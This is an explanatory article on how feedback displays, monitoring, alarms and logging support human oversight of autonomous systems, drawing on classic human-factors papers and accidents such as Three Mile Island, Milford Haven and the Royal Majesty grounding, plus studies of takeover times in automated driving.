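# Human feedback, monitoring and logging in the design of autonomous systems

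## What feedback, monitoring and logging do in an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a sustained period without a person directing each one. Examples include aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars, pavement delivery robots, stock-trading programs and AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks with many steps. Every autonomous system still has an operator, the person responsible for it while it runs, who may sit on board, work at a control desk or give it tasks by computer.

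Because operators do not direct each step, they depend on what the system shows them. Feedback is the information a running system gives its operator about its state, actions, intentions and limits. Monitoring means that people or other software watch the system to notice when it goes wrong. Either can be present without the other, as when a system sends feedback that nobody watches or an operator watches a screen that shows nothing useful. Logging means keeping a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did, so that people can review it later.

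Oversight is the arrangement by which people see what a system does, intervene, and correct it afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Someone must deliberately assign the job to people trained for it, and oversight succeeds only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

### The oversight loop at a kerb

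Delivery robots are a convenient example because the whole loop is small enough to follow. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study of how people operate these robots remotely, describes them as mostly autonomous, with human operators in support.

Suppose one of these robots reaches a crossing where roadworks have replaced the ramp with a step. Its cameras detect the step, its software determines that the wheels cannot climb it, and the robot stops. It sends an operator its position, a camera picture and the reason for the stop. The operator either picks a different crossing and lets the robot drive there itself (remote assistance) or takes over the steering and speed (remote driving). Meanwhile, the robot's computer records the camera images and the software's decisions. Later that week, an engineer reviews the robots' records, sees that several stopped at the same place, and corrects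 the map.

Any of these links can fail. For example, if the robot wedges a wheel against the step and its software keeps counting the wheel's turns as progress, the operator's screen shows the robot moving. The software sends no message because it has not detected the fault.

If the robot does register the stop but sends no message, it stands there until somebody complains. The detection delay is the time between a system's harmful action and the moment its operator learns of it. Without feedback, that delay depends on when a bystander reports the problem. Pedestrians can see the obstruction, and ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026) describes a runner's video of several robots from the company Coco blocking a pavement. If the message does arrive but nobody reads it because the operator is busy with another robot, the failure is in monitoring rather than feedback.

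An operator who can read a robot's message but cannot reroute or steer the robot can only watch. Bystanders sometimes step in. Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss (2022), in *With a Little Help of Humans*, studied people who chose to help delivery robots stuck in snow. Such help does not replace a working control. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of human control when an overseer is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to do so.

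Without logs, the operator frees the robot but nobody learns why it stopped. The cause might be a wrong map, a dirty camera or the roadworks, and each needs a different fix. In March 2026, robots from two companies, Serve Robotics and Coco, crashed into Chicago bus shelters within 48 hours. According to Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters*, neither company had explained its crash; Serve was reviewing the incident and Coco had opened an internal investigation. Such investigations have little evidence to work with unless the robot recorded what it sensed just before the crash. If nobody acts on the records, the robots keep stopping at the same step every day and operators have to keep rescuing them.

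Gaube and colleagues call the first half of the loop real-time oversight. It runs in seconds or minutes and protects the current delivery. The second half, which they call systemic oversight, runs over days or weeks and protects later deliveries. They also add a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces regulations and contracts.

How much feedback, monitoring and logging a company must build into an autonomous system is unsettled. Earlier Swedish trials of self-driving shuttle buses required a safety driver, but Stockholm received its first unaccompanied robot fleet in 2025. In *Autonomous Delivery Robots in Dense Urban Environments*, Pelikan, Rudmark and colleagues (2026) report that legislators have so far given limited guidance on fail-safe behaviour and human involvement. Participants in their project were also unsure who is liable when, for example, an illegally placed shop sign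 obstructs a robot.

### Shneiderman's 2007 column

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, published a two-page opinion column in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2007. His central claim was that using the term "autonomous" might lead some designers to assume high reliability and, as a result, to reduce feedback to operators, inhibit human control and fail to record performance for people to review.

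Against the omissions he set three provisions, which he called monitoring, control and logging.

- Monitoring tools inform people of the system's current state and activities, so his term takes in feedback as well as watching. Battery level and location are easy to show. Other states are complex enough to need elaborate visual displays.
- Control runs from a plain shutdown command, through revisions to a schedule, up to a change of goal that forces the system to rework its plans. An operator needs to understand the situation, and what an intervention will do to it, before making one.
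- Logging lets people go over a single operation, as a sports team reviews a match, and trace the cause of a malfunction. It also lets the developers of the next version compare hundreds of sessions. Flight data recorders were his model of the practice.

Shneiderman gave two main examples, airbags and unmanned aircraft. Airbags in their early years saved an estimated 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States, but may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year by deploying in low-speed crashes. Once these facts were clear, developers improved the design and let drivers change the settings when a child sat in the passenger seat. Designers of unmanned aircraft first assumed that autonomy would be high, then found that operators had to monitor and control many parts of a successful flight. Shneiderman still expected autonomy to increase as designers identified the patterns of failure and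 made room for human decisions at critical points.

Neither example fully supports the claim. An airbag has to fire faster than any driver could respond, as he acknowledged, so live monitoring could not have saved those children. Knowledge of past deaths helped, as did the redesign and driver-controlled setting that followed. The aircraft example supports the claim better, since the designers did overestimate autonomy, but he named no designer who left out a display or a log because of a word. The column contains no measurements of how often that happens or how much difference the three provisions make.

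Shneiderman also wrote that new systems often require monitoring, but that monitoring can decrease as trust increases. However, research from the 1980s gives reason to think that problems start when people trust a system more and monitor it less.

### Bainbridge: the leftover tasks

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, these tasks are monitoring the automatic equipment and taking over when it fails.

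Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in as few actions as possible, while one who is out of practice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. The out-of-practice operator then cannot easily tell whether the readings show a fault in the plant or the effects of a clumsy correction. Operators also need to know the plant's present condition. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone called on suddenly in an emergency has had no such time. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

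Watching is no easier. She cited vigilance experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can alert the operator, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers had tried to force attention by making operators write a log, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This is an objection to logging as a way to keep a person alert, not to automatic records used for later review. Even an attentive person cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

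Her remedies mostly concern the operator. They include a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that isn't possible, and alarms, with further alarms on the alarms where necessary. Automatic equipment should fail obviously. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds she wanted reliable automatic protection, and if nobody could provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not exist. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most operator training.

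### Norman: the silent autopilot

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) accepted most of this diagnosis but argued that the trouble is caused by inadequate feedback and wrongly blamed on "overautomation". He wrote the paper for a Royal Society meeting, and it was due to appear in the society's *Philosophical Transactions* in 1990.

His best-known case is a China Airlines Boeing 747 that slowly lost power from its outer right engine in 1985. The loss would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. The crew then had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled into a dive and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In another case, an autopilot corrected for the growing imbalance from a fuel leak without alerting the crew. They caught the problem only because the second officer noticed a puzzling fuel gauge reading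 and mentioned it.

Norman then asked his readers to imagine a captain who hands the controls to a first officer instead of an autopilot. The flying is just as automatic from the captain's point of view, but the first officer would probably remark that the aircraft seemed to need more and more correction, and the captain would start to wonder why. On this view, delegation is harmless as long as the person or system flying the aircraft keeps reporting how the flight is going.

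Norman described a case with no automation, a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The captain, who hardly ever answered callouts, had become incapacitated, and the first officer failed to realise it. However, this case does not wholly support Norman's argument.

 

In a United Airlines simulator study, captains feigned subtle incapacitation during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. So human colleagues do not reliably provide the commentary assumed in the thought experiment. Norman planned to run the thought experiment as a formal study but had not yet done so.

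In his account, designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it. A designer asked to build a device that controls some function has finished when the device does so, and a display for the crew looks like an extra. Unlike Shneiderman's explanation, this one does not depend on a misleading word.

He proposed making automation either less intelligent or more so, because the automation of his day was good enough to take over from people but not good enough to handle every abnormality or discuss it with them. He wanted continual, unobtrusive feedback, much like the talk of a good crew, and he thought alarms with a single threshold were a bad substitute. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a system that could give such feedback in general. A program to report excessive rudder correction would be easy to write, but the next problem would involve some other part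 of the aircraft.

### Where the two would send a designer

Bainbridge and Norman agree about the 747. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, and recommended that the equipment also monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement. The two differ on where else designers should put their effort. Bainbridge would have them plan for operators to practice through regular manual flying and simulator sessions, and slow the machine's decisions where a person must keep up with them. Norman would have them work on what the machine communicates, or else remove some of the automation.

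The choice matters most for an operator with excellent feedback and no recent practice. With Norman's remedy, that person would learn early that something was wrong and have more time to respond, but would not regain the ability to fly the aircraft by hand. With Bainbridge's remedy, a well-drilled pilot who learns of the fault in the last seconds may still be too late. She also doubted that operators would watch a display if the computer behind it hardly ever failed. Norman's own paper supports her doubt with an example of an operator missing available information. In an informal simulator rerun of the fuel leak, the second officer again missed the turned control wheel, although he had read the accident report. Norman concluded that the wheel was a poor cue, which is also fair.

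Both arguments concern an operator who is out of the loop, meaning one who has lost track of the system or lost practice, and so intervenes late or badly. The phrase goes back at least to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, and researchers have used it loosely since. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, found that even their own group of specialists disagreed about what "the loop" was. They settled on two tests, whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether the driver monitors the driving situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, and one who only monitors is on the loop. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even if they are physically controlling the vehicle. The researchers treated these states as points on a continuum. Their definition describes what the driver is doing and leaves the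 later effect on performance to be measured.

Automation bias, a different failing, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions despite contrary evidence. For example, an operator might approve the delivery robot's proposed crossing even though the camera shows a trench across it. The operator may be alert and watching the screen, so better feedback alone may not help.

### Three questions for the evidence

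Shneiderman's claim bundles together several things that evidence can test separately.

Useful evidence on the effectiveness of these provisions compares people who have a given display, control or record with people who do not. There are reasons to doubt that the provisions work. Green's 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight required, and that such policies can create a false sense of security. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that relies on other people's studies, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and contends that extended use erodes the abilities that oversight needs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adds that a user may keep reviewing and approving an agent's actions while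 paying only superficial attention to the details that need judgement.

To find out whether feedback, monitoring and logging are neglected, researchers would need to count what developers ship and what they and their customers spend on it. The effect of the word "autonomous" is harder to isolate, because a missing log looks the same whether the designer trusted that label, ran short of money or, as Norman supposed, simply did what the brief asked.

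Accident files are limited evidence on whether neglecting feedback, monitoring and logging causes harm. Investigators can often establish that an operator did not know something, but to blame the missing feedback they must also show that the operator could have used it in time. That is plausible for the slow engine failure on the 747 and impossible for an airbag. Accident files also leave out the systems that ran for years with poor feedback and no useful logs and never crashed.

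## What the system tells its operator

A display for an autonomous system should convey six things: the actual state of the equipment (not just the commanded state), the mode the system is in, what it has just done, what it will do next, how reliable its information is, and how close it is to the limit of what it can handle. Accidents have shown the harm that can result when any one of these is missing. In several of them, the information was in the equipment, or even on a screen, but never reached the person who needed it.

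*Building Better Interfaces for Remote Autonomous Systems* (Oury and Ritter, 2021) describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley (1996) that sorted operator errors in aviation by where the operator's awareness failed. In about 75 per cent of cases, the operator misread or never perceived the necessary information. In about 20 per cent, the operator perceived the information but did not understand it, and in under 5 per cent the operator failed to predict what would happen next. The most common single error, at 35 per cent, was not attending to information that was in front of the operator. These percentages do not show how far the operator or the display was at fault, since an operator may overlook information because the display makes it easy to overlook.

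Accident rates are weak evidence for a similar reason. Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, in *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, cite 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours for large US drones, compared with about one for crewed aircraft. They list poorly designed control-station interfaces among the leading causes. But drone technology was also less mature, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to poor interfaces.

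### Commanded state and actual state

At 36 seconds after 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor was running at 97 per cent power, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission that investigated it. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and within seconds a relief valve opened to reduce it, as designed. The valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

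The plant had added a light for this valve to the control panel because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. But the President's Commission found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators saw the indication they expected and believed the valve was shut. They did not stop the leak until 6:22, when they closed a second valve in the same line. By then the core was badly short of water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

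A light that shows only the command sent to a valve is easy to build, because the circuit that drives the valve already carries that command. To show the valve's real position, a designer has to fit a sensor to the valve. The simpler light is arguably worse than no light, since an operator without one would have had to look for other evidence. The available evidence included a hot pipe beyond the valve, but the operators had grown used to high readings there because of an earlier leak. There were also gauges for the tank that received the water, but they stood behind the main panel.

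Two more of the six items were missing that morning. The control room had no meter showing how close the cooling water was to boiling, the limit that mattered. The operators judged the amount of water from the level in one vessel. That level rose as steam formed elsewhere in the circuit, so they cut back the emergency cooling. US regulators later required plants to display the margin to boiling. The record of recent events, a printed list of alarms, ran more than two and a half hours late, so it was useless for reconstructing what the plant had just done.

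Better displays would have solved only part of the problem. The President's Commission also found that the operators had never received specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core. But they would not have needed that training to understand a light wired to the valve's position. The light would have shown within the first minute that the valve was open, and they already had a way to isolate the leak.

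Fifteen years later, the computerised control room at the Texaco oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had the same fault. On 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the refinery, and staff shut down every unit except one. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, by the Belgian government's chemical-risk directorate, a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. When the level recovered, one valve failed to reopen, although the control room showed it as open, and liquid kept entering vessels that it could not leave.

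*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists the lack of a process overview on the screens as a deficiency. If a screen had displayed the flow into each vessel beside the flow out, the operators could have seen that liquid was accumulating, whatever the valve symbol showed. The overfilled system eventually burst a corroded pipe and released about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports 26 injuries and a rebuilding cost of some £48 million.

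### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. The 677-nautical-mile voyage normally took about 41 hours. The autopilot steered along a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what followed.

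At 12:52 the GPS antenna cable partly separated at its connection. The receiver lost the satellite signal and switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. Satellite data returned briefly, then stopped for good at 13:11. The receiver's dead reckoning did not account for wind or current, and an east-northeast wind gradually pushed the ship west of its track.

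The receiver signaled the change in four ways. It chirped for a total of one second. It showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" in very small characters on a screen about three inches high, in the chart room behind the officers' main console. It marked its data as invalid in the messages it sent to the autopilot. It also closed a switch that could have set off a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

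The autopilot did not read the marking. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or a frozen position. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using the data would check whether it was valid. Information about the data's reliability therefore passed only between the two machines, and the main console went on showing a detailed map with the ship on course.

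Another safeguard failed because it relied on the same data as the system it was checking, a problem that extends well beyond ships. The autopilot compared its own dead-reckoning estimate with the GPS position and sounded an alarm if they differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed inputs, so they agreed almost perfectly while the ship drifted miles away from both. The captain's own check had the same defect. He required officers to plot the position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the map.

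The chart room had another navigation receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land. It showed the correct position when the captain had it checked just after the grounding. The autopilot could take positions from either receiver but could not compare them. The NTSB concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two positions and set off an alarm when they disagreed. Boeing's alert for disagreement between two sensors on the 737 MAX uses the same principle.

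The evidence became more obvious on the second evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. Soon after 20:30, lookouts told the officer who had relieved him about red lights that are not normally visible from the traffic lanes. That officer acknowledged the report but took no action. He did not see the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When a lookout later reported blue and white water straight ahead, he again took no action.

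The depth sounder could have warned the officers of shallow water. They normally set its alarm for less than three metres of water under the keel, but it was still at zero, the setting for harbours. With the usual setting, the alarm might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. At 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket, 17 miles from its intended track. None of the 1,509 people aboard were injured, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

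The problem went undetected for about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of satellite data. The NTSB's figure of more than 34 hours fits a count from the ship's departure. Either way, the officers had ample time to act on a warning, which makes the case against the display unusually strong. The investigators judged that a GPS alarm that sounded until someone silenced it would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

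The officers' conduct complicates that case. They knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen the letters before. Yet they read coordinates from the same small screen hour after hour without noticing the letters, much as Bainbridge had warned that people can write down numbers without taking them in. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause, which also cited poor training, the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the autopilot's loud position alarm, and the officers had come to treat its silence as proof that all was well.

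### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes what a control does or what a display means. Mode confusion occurs when an operator acts as though the system were in a different mode. On the Royal Majesty, the same map symbol could stand for a measured position or an estimate, and the main console did not show which it was.

The confusion can also begin with the operator's own command. In January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but they considered whether the crew had confused two descent modes. The same knob set either an angle of descent or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. In angle mode, "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, while in vertical-speed mode, "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times as steep. Airbus later changed the vertical-speed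 display to show all four digits, so that a pilot who overlooked the mode label could still see the difference.

Mode changes that the system makes by itself are harder to follow, since the operator has no action to remember. Sarter and Woods (1994) put 20 experienced airline pilots through a simulated flight and traced most of their difficulties with the automation to poor awareness of modes and gaps in their understanding of how the modes interacted. The study had no comparison group with a better display, so it did not measure whether one would help. The Royal Majesty case suggests that the display needs to show the mode where the operator is already looking, and to indicate a change of mode for longer than a one-second chirp.

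### Explaining actions and intentions

Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits in the 1980s, found that pilots asked three questions about their automation: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci, Boyce and colleagues, 2014) turned much the same questions into a model for designing displays. An agent here is software that proposes or carries out plans, and its transparency is how well a person can understand its intentions, reasoning and expected results.

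The model has three levels. The first covers the agent's present status, goals and actions. The second adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The third adds what the agent expects to happen and how uncertain that prediction is. The levels correspond to perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting it forward, the same three stages that Jones and Endsley used to sort aviation errors. For the delivery robot at the blocked kerb, the first level would be "stopped, planning a detour", the second "step too high for wheels", and the third "arrival eight minutes late, crossing may also be closed".

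Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Every participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with the first level of information, one with the first two and one with all three. In each block the agent's first choice was wrong three times because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so participants had to decide when to accept its advice.

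Accuracy and trust rose as transparency increased. Response time did not lengthen, and neither the participants' ratings nor the objective measures showed a rise in workload. These results count against the objection that extra information must slow an operator down, although the researchers noted that earlier studies had found that it did. The agent's error rate also limits how widely the results apply. An operator who receives bad advice in three missions out of eight has good reason to read the explanation each time, but may stop reading it if the agent errs only once in several thousand.

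Another experiment from the same research group found that too much explanation did harm. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen, Barnes and Hancock had participants guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with command. An agent suggested route changes and was right 66 per cent of the time. One group saw no reasoning, another saw the agent's reasons, and a third saw the reasons with further detail. Seeing the reasons improved performance and made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions, but with the further detail, performance fell and automation bias rose again.

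Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) reviewed 17 studies in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found that transparency had a promising effect on operators' situation awareness and performance, generally without adding workload. The studies differed in what they displayed and how, so the review supports well-chosen explanations rather than a general rule that operators should see more.

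An automated aid's confidence is harder for operators to use than its reasons. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) compared both in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*. Participants chose which unmanned vehicle to send on each mission, with advice from an automated aid. Greater transparency made their decisions faster and more accurate and lowered their perceived workload. Some participants also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They relied less on advice with the lower rating, but they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, and were no more accurate overall than participants who saw no rating. A two-level label may be too coarse to help, because it gives an operator a reason to doubt the advice but no way to resolve that doubt. The Royal Majesty's invalid-data marking, by contrast,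 identified a specific fault that an officer could have checked against another receiver.

People other than the operator may need to know what a system will do next. Hoem and colleagues describe a proposal by Porathe for autonomous ships to share a live chart showing their planned movements and the vessels their sensors have detected. The crew of a fishing boat could then see whether an approaching ship had detected them and which way it was going to turn. The proposal is a design argument, and most of the ship projects Hoem and colleagues reviewed were too early in development to test it.

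### Alarms and false alarms

Few people can watch a display continuously, so designers add alarms. The simplest alarm compares one measurement with a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real faults but also causes more false alarms. Norman objected to using such alarms in place of continual feedback, partly because each one responds to a single measurement regardless of the others.

When faults are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's delivery robots make 10,000 trips a month and a wheel jams on ten of them. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the jams and wrongly signals a jam on 2 per cent of the healthy trips will raise about 10 true alarms and 200 false ones, so less than 5 per cent of the alarms the operator receives will be true.

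If *p* is the share of trips with a fault, *h* the share of faults that the detector catches and *f* the share of healthy trips on which it sounds, the probability that an alarm is real is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When faults are rare, (1 − *p*) is close to one, so even a small *f* can produce more false alarms than real ones. If the company raised the threshold, for example, false alarms might fall to 0.1 per cent of healthy trips, but detection might also fall to 80 per cent of faults.

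| Threshold | Jams caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 10 | About 200 | 4.7 per cent |
| High | 8 | About 10 | 44 per cent |

The low threshold is safer only if the operator investigates all 210 alarms as carefully as the first. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) gave 32 students a tracking task and a system to monitor, with an automated aid that tended either to miss faults or to raise false alarms. The aid prone to false alarms damaged overall performance more. Participants responded less readily to its alarms and relied on it less when it was silent, whereas the aid that missed faults mainly reduced their reliance on its silence. The high threshold may therefore protect more robots in practice, although that conclusion would not hold where a single missed fault could kill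 someone.

### Alarm floods

One fault in a large plant can push many measurements past their thresholds within minutes, causing what engineers call an alarm flood. At Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms sounded early in the accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

The best-known figures come from the explosion at the Milford Haven refinery. *Better Alarm Handling* (2000), an information sheet for industry from the British regulator, reports that the refinery's two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one about every two and a half seconds. If reading each alarm took that long, an operator would have had no time to consider why a vessel was filling. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, also records that the alarms overwhelmed the operators and that the screen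 layout made the cause hard to understand.

Industry guidance now includes figures for how many alarms an operator can handle. EEMUA 191, first published in 1999 by a British association of equipment users, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the ten minutes after a major upset, it rates fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, uses similar rates for each operator. An average of about one alarm in ten minutes is acceptable, and two is the most that is manageable. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had divided the work equally, each would have faced about 125 alarms in ten minutes, more than twelve times the flood threshold.

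These limits are working targets rather than measured boundaries of human ability. Ten alarms with unrelated causes can be harder to handle than thirty that clearly come from one stopped pump. A plant can also meet a yearly average while failing badly during the hour when its operators most need help.

The alarm floods support the objection that operators already receive too much information, which is a good reason not to add a message for every fact a machine can report. But the Milford Haven operators, who had hundreds of alarms, also lacked a reliable indication that one valve was shut. More alarms would have made their position worse, while a single summary of flows in and out might have improved it. Similarly, in the convoy experiment, the agent's reasons helped but the additional detail did not.

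Choosing alarms starts with asking what the operator should do about each one. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* recommends documenting the necessary response and limiting the total to a number that the person at the control board can effectively monitor. If nobody can name a response, the message belongs in a log or on a status page. Software can also hold back alarms that merely follow from another, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that has already stopped, but a rule that hides expected consequences can also hide a second, unrelated fault.

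An alarm's timing matters as much. The Royal Majesty's officers needed one persistent alarm at 12:52, when they had more than a day to act and little else competing for their attention. The NTSB recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them. Applying that rule to all 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have kept the operators busy silencing them. The rule suits the loss of a ship's satellite position because the event is rare, the consequences are serious, and the officer has a definite response, which is to compare the position with the other receiver's.

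## Keeping a human supervisor ready to take over

Unlike the Royal Majesty's officers, the driver of an automated car may have only a few seconds to act on a warning. In a takeover, the system passes control to a human, at the request of either. This involves several steps, and each takes up some of that time.

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway when its camera loses the lane markings at roadworks. The software detects that it has reached a limit and sounds a tone. The driver looks up and sees cones, a lorry alongside and a lane that bends to the left. She has to work out which of these matters, choose between braking and steering, and move her hands and feet. The software may detect the problem late, or the driver may look at the right thing without realising that the car won't deal with it.

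How much warning drivers get depends on the type of system. With partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being asked. With conditional automation (Level 3), drivers may attend to something else until the car asks them to take over. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping systems, calls this request a transition demand. The car keeps driving after it issues the demand, but if the driver does not respond, it starts to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.

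### Seconds and metres

At 29 metres per second, or about 65 mph, a car travels 58 metres in two seconds and 290 metres in ten. Its total stopping distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the driver acts and *a* is the braking deceleration. Firm braking at 7 metres per second squared adds about 60 metres, so a driver who takes two seconds to respond needs 118 metres to stop, and one who takes ten needs 350.

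Ten seconds is generous, but a car can give that much notice only of limits it can foresee. The Uber test car described below had a laser scanner (lidar) with a range of a little over 100 metres and a long-range radar that reached 180 metres. At 29 metres per second, a car covers those distances in about three and a half seconds and six seconds. Such a car could give warning well before it left its mapped route, but it could not give ten seconds' notice of a stationary lorry, so its software would have to handle the lorry itself.

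In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined the mean takeover times from 129 studies. They found that drivers took over faster, on average, when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. Drivers were slower when they were holding a device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

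These average takeover times are hard to interpret because urgency affects how quickly drivers respond. A driver who takes five seconds may need that long or may see no reason to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues called for research that separates ability from motivation. Prior experience also complicates the averages, since a volunteer on a third simulated takeover is better prepared than a driver facing a first one after months of uneventful commuting.

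The average takeover time is also the wrong figure for setting a safe limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the spread of takeover times grew with the mean, so conditions that slow the typical driver also produce more very slow takeovers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, pointed out that collisions come from these outliers. They also noted that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over but not how well. A driver who grabs the wheel in two seconds may still steer into the next lane without checking it.

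Accident investigations have recorded a few takeover times outside the laboratory. About 19 minutes before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the Uber car alerted its operator that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In a Ford that later crashed in San Antonio, the driver put his hands back on the wheel within two seconds of each of two visual prompts. Both people responded quickly to a clear request, but neither received one in time to avoid the crash.

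### Why watching fails

Partial automation requires a driver to notice hazards without being prompted by the car. Bainbridge's objection to long, quiet watches applies here because the driver has almost nothing to do when the car handles a route well. Each uneventful trip also gives the driver more reason to think watching is unnecessary. By the time of the Tempe crash, the operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the automation on, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

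The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) distinguishes unintentional driver disengagement, as when a driver's mind wanders because nothing demands attention, from deliberate misuse, such as texting or watching a video. The report cites several road studies in which drivers using partial automation handled phones and in-car screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when they drove manually.

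*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) suggests that keeping drivers' eyes on the road is not enough to keep them ready to take over. In three test-track experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not respond to the obstacle, so the driver had to.

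The researchers used reminders to supervise, which kept drivers' eyes on the path and hands on the wheel. They also gave drivers explicit instructions about the system's limitations and the drivers' own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they needed to act, because half an hour of smooth driving had led them to expect that the car would. With a sample of 76, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19 to 39 per cent. The count also combines the two obstacles, and driving over a bag is a less serious mistake than hitting a car. But even about 19 per cent would be a poor result for people who were watching the road and knew they were responsible.

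### The Uber test car in Tempe

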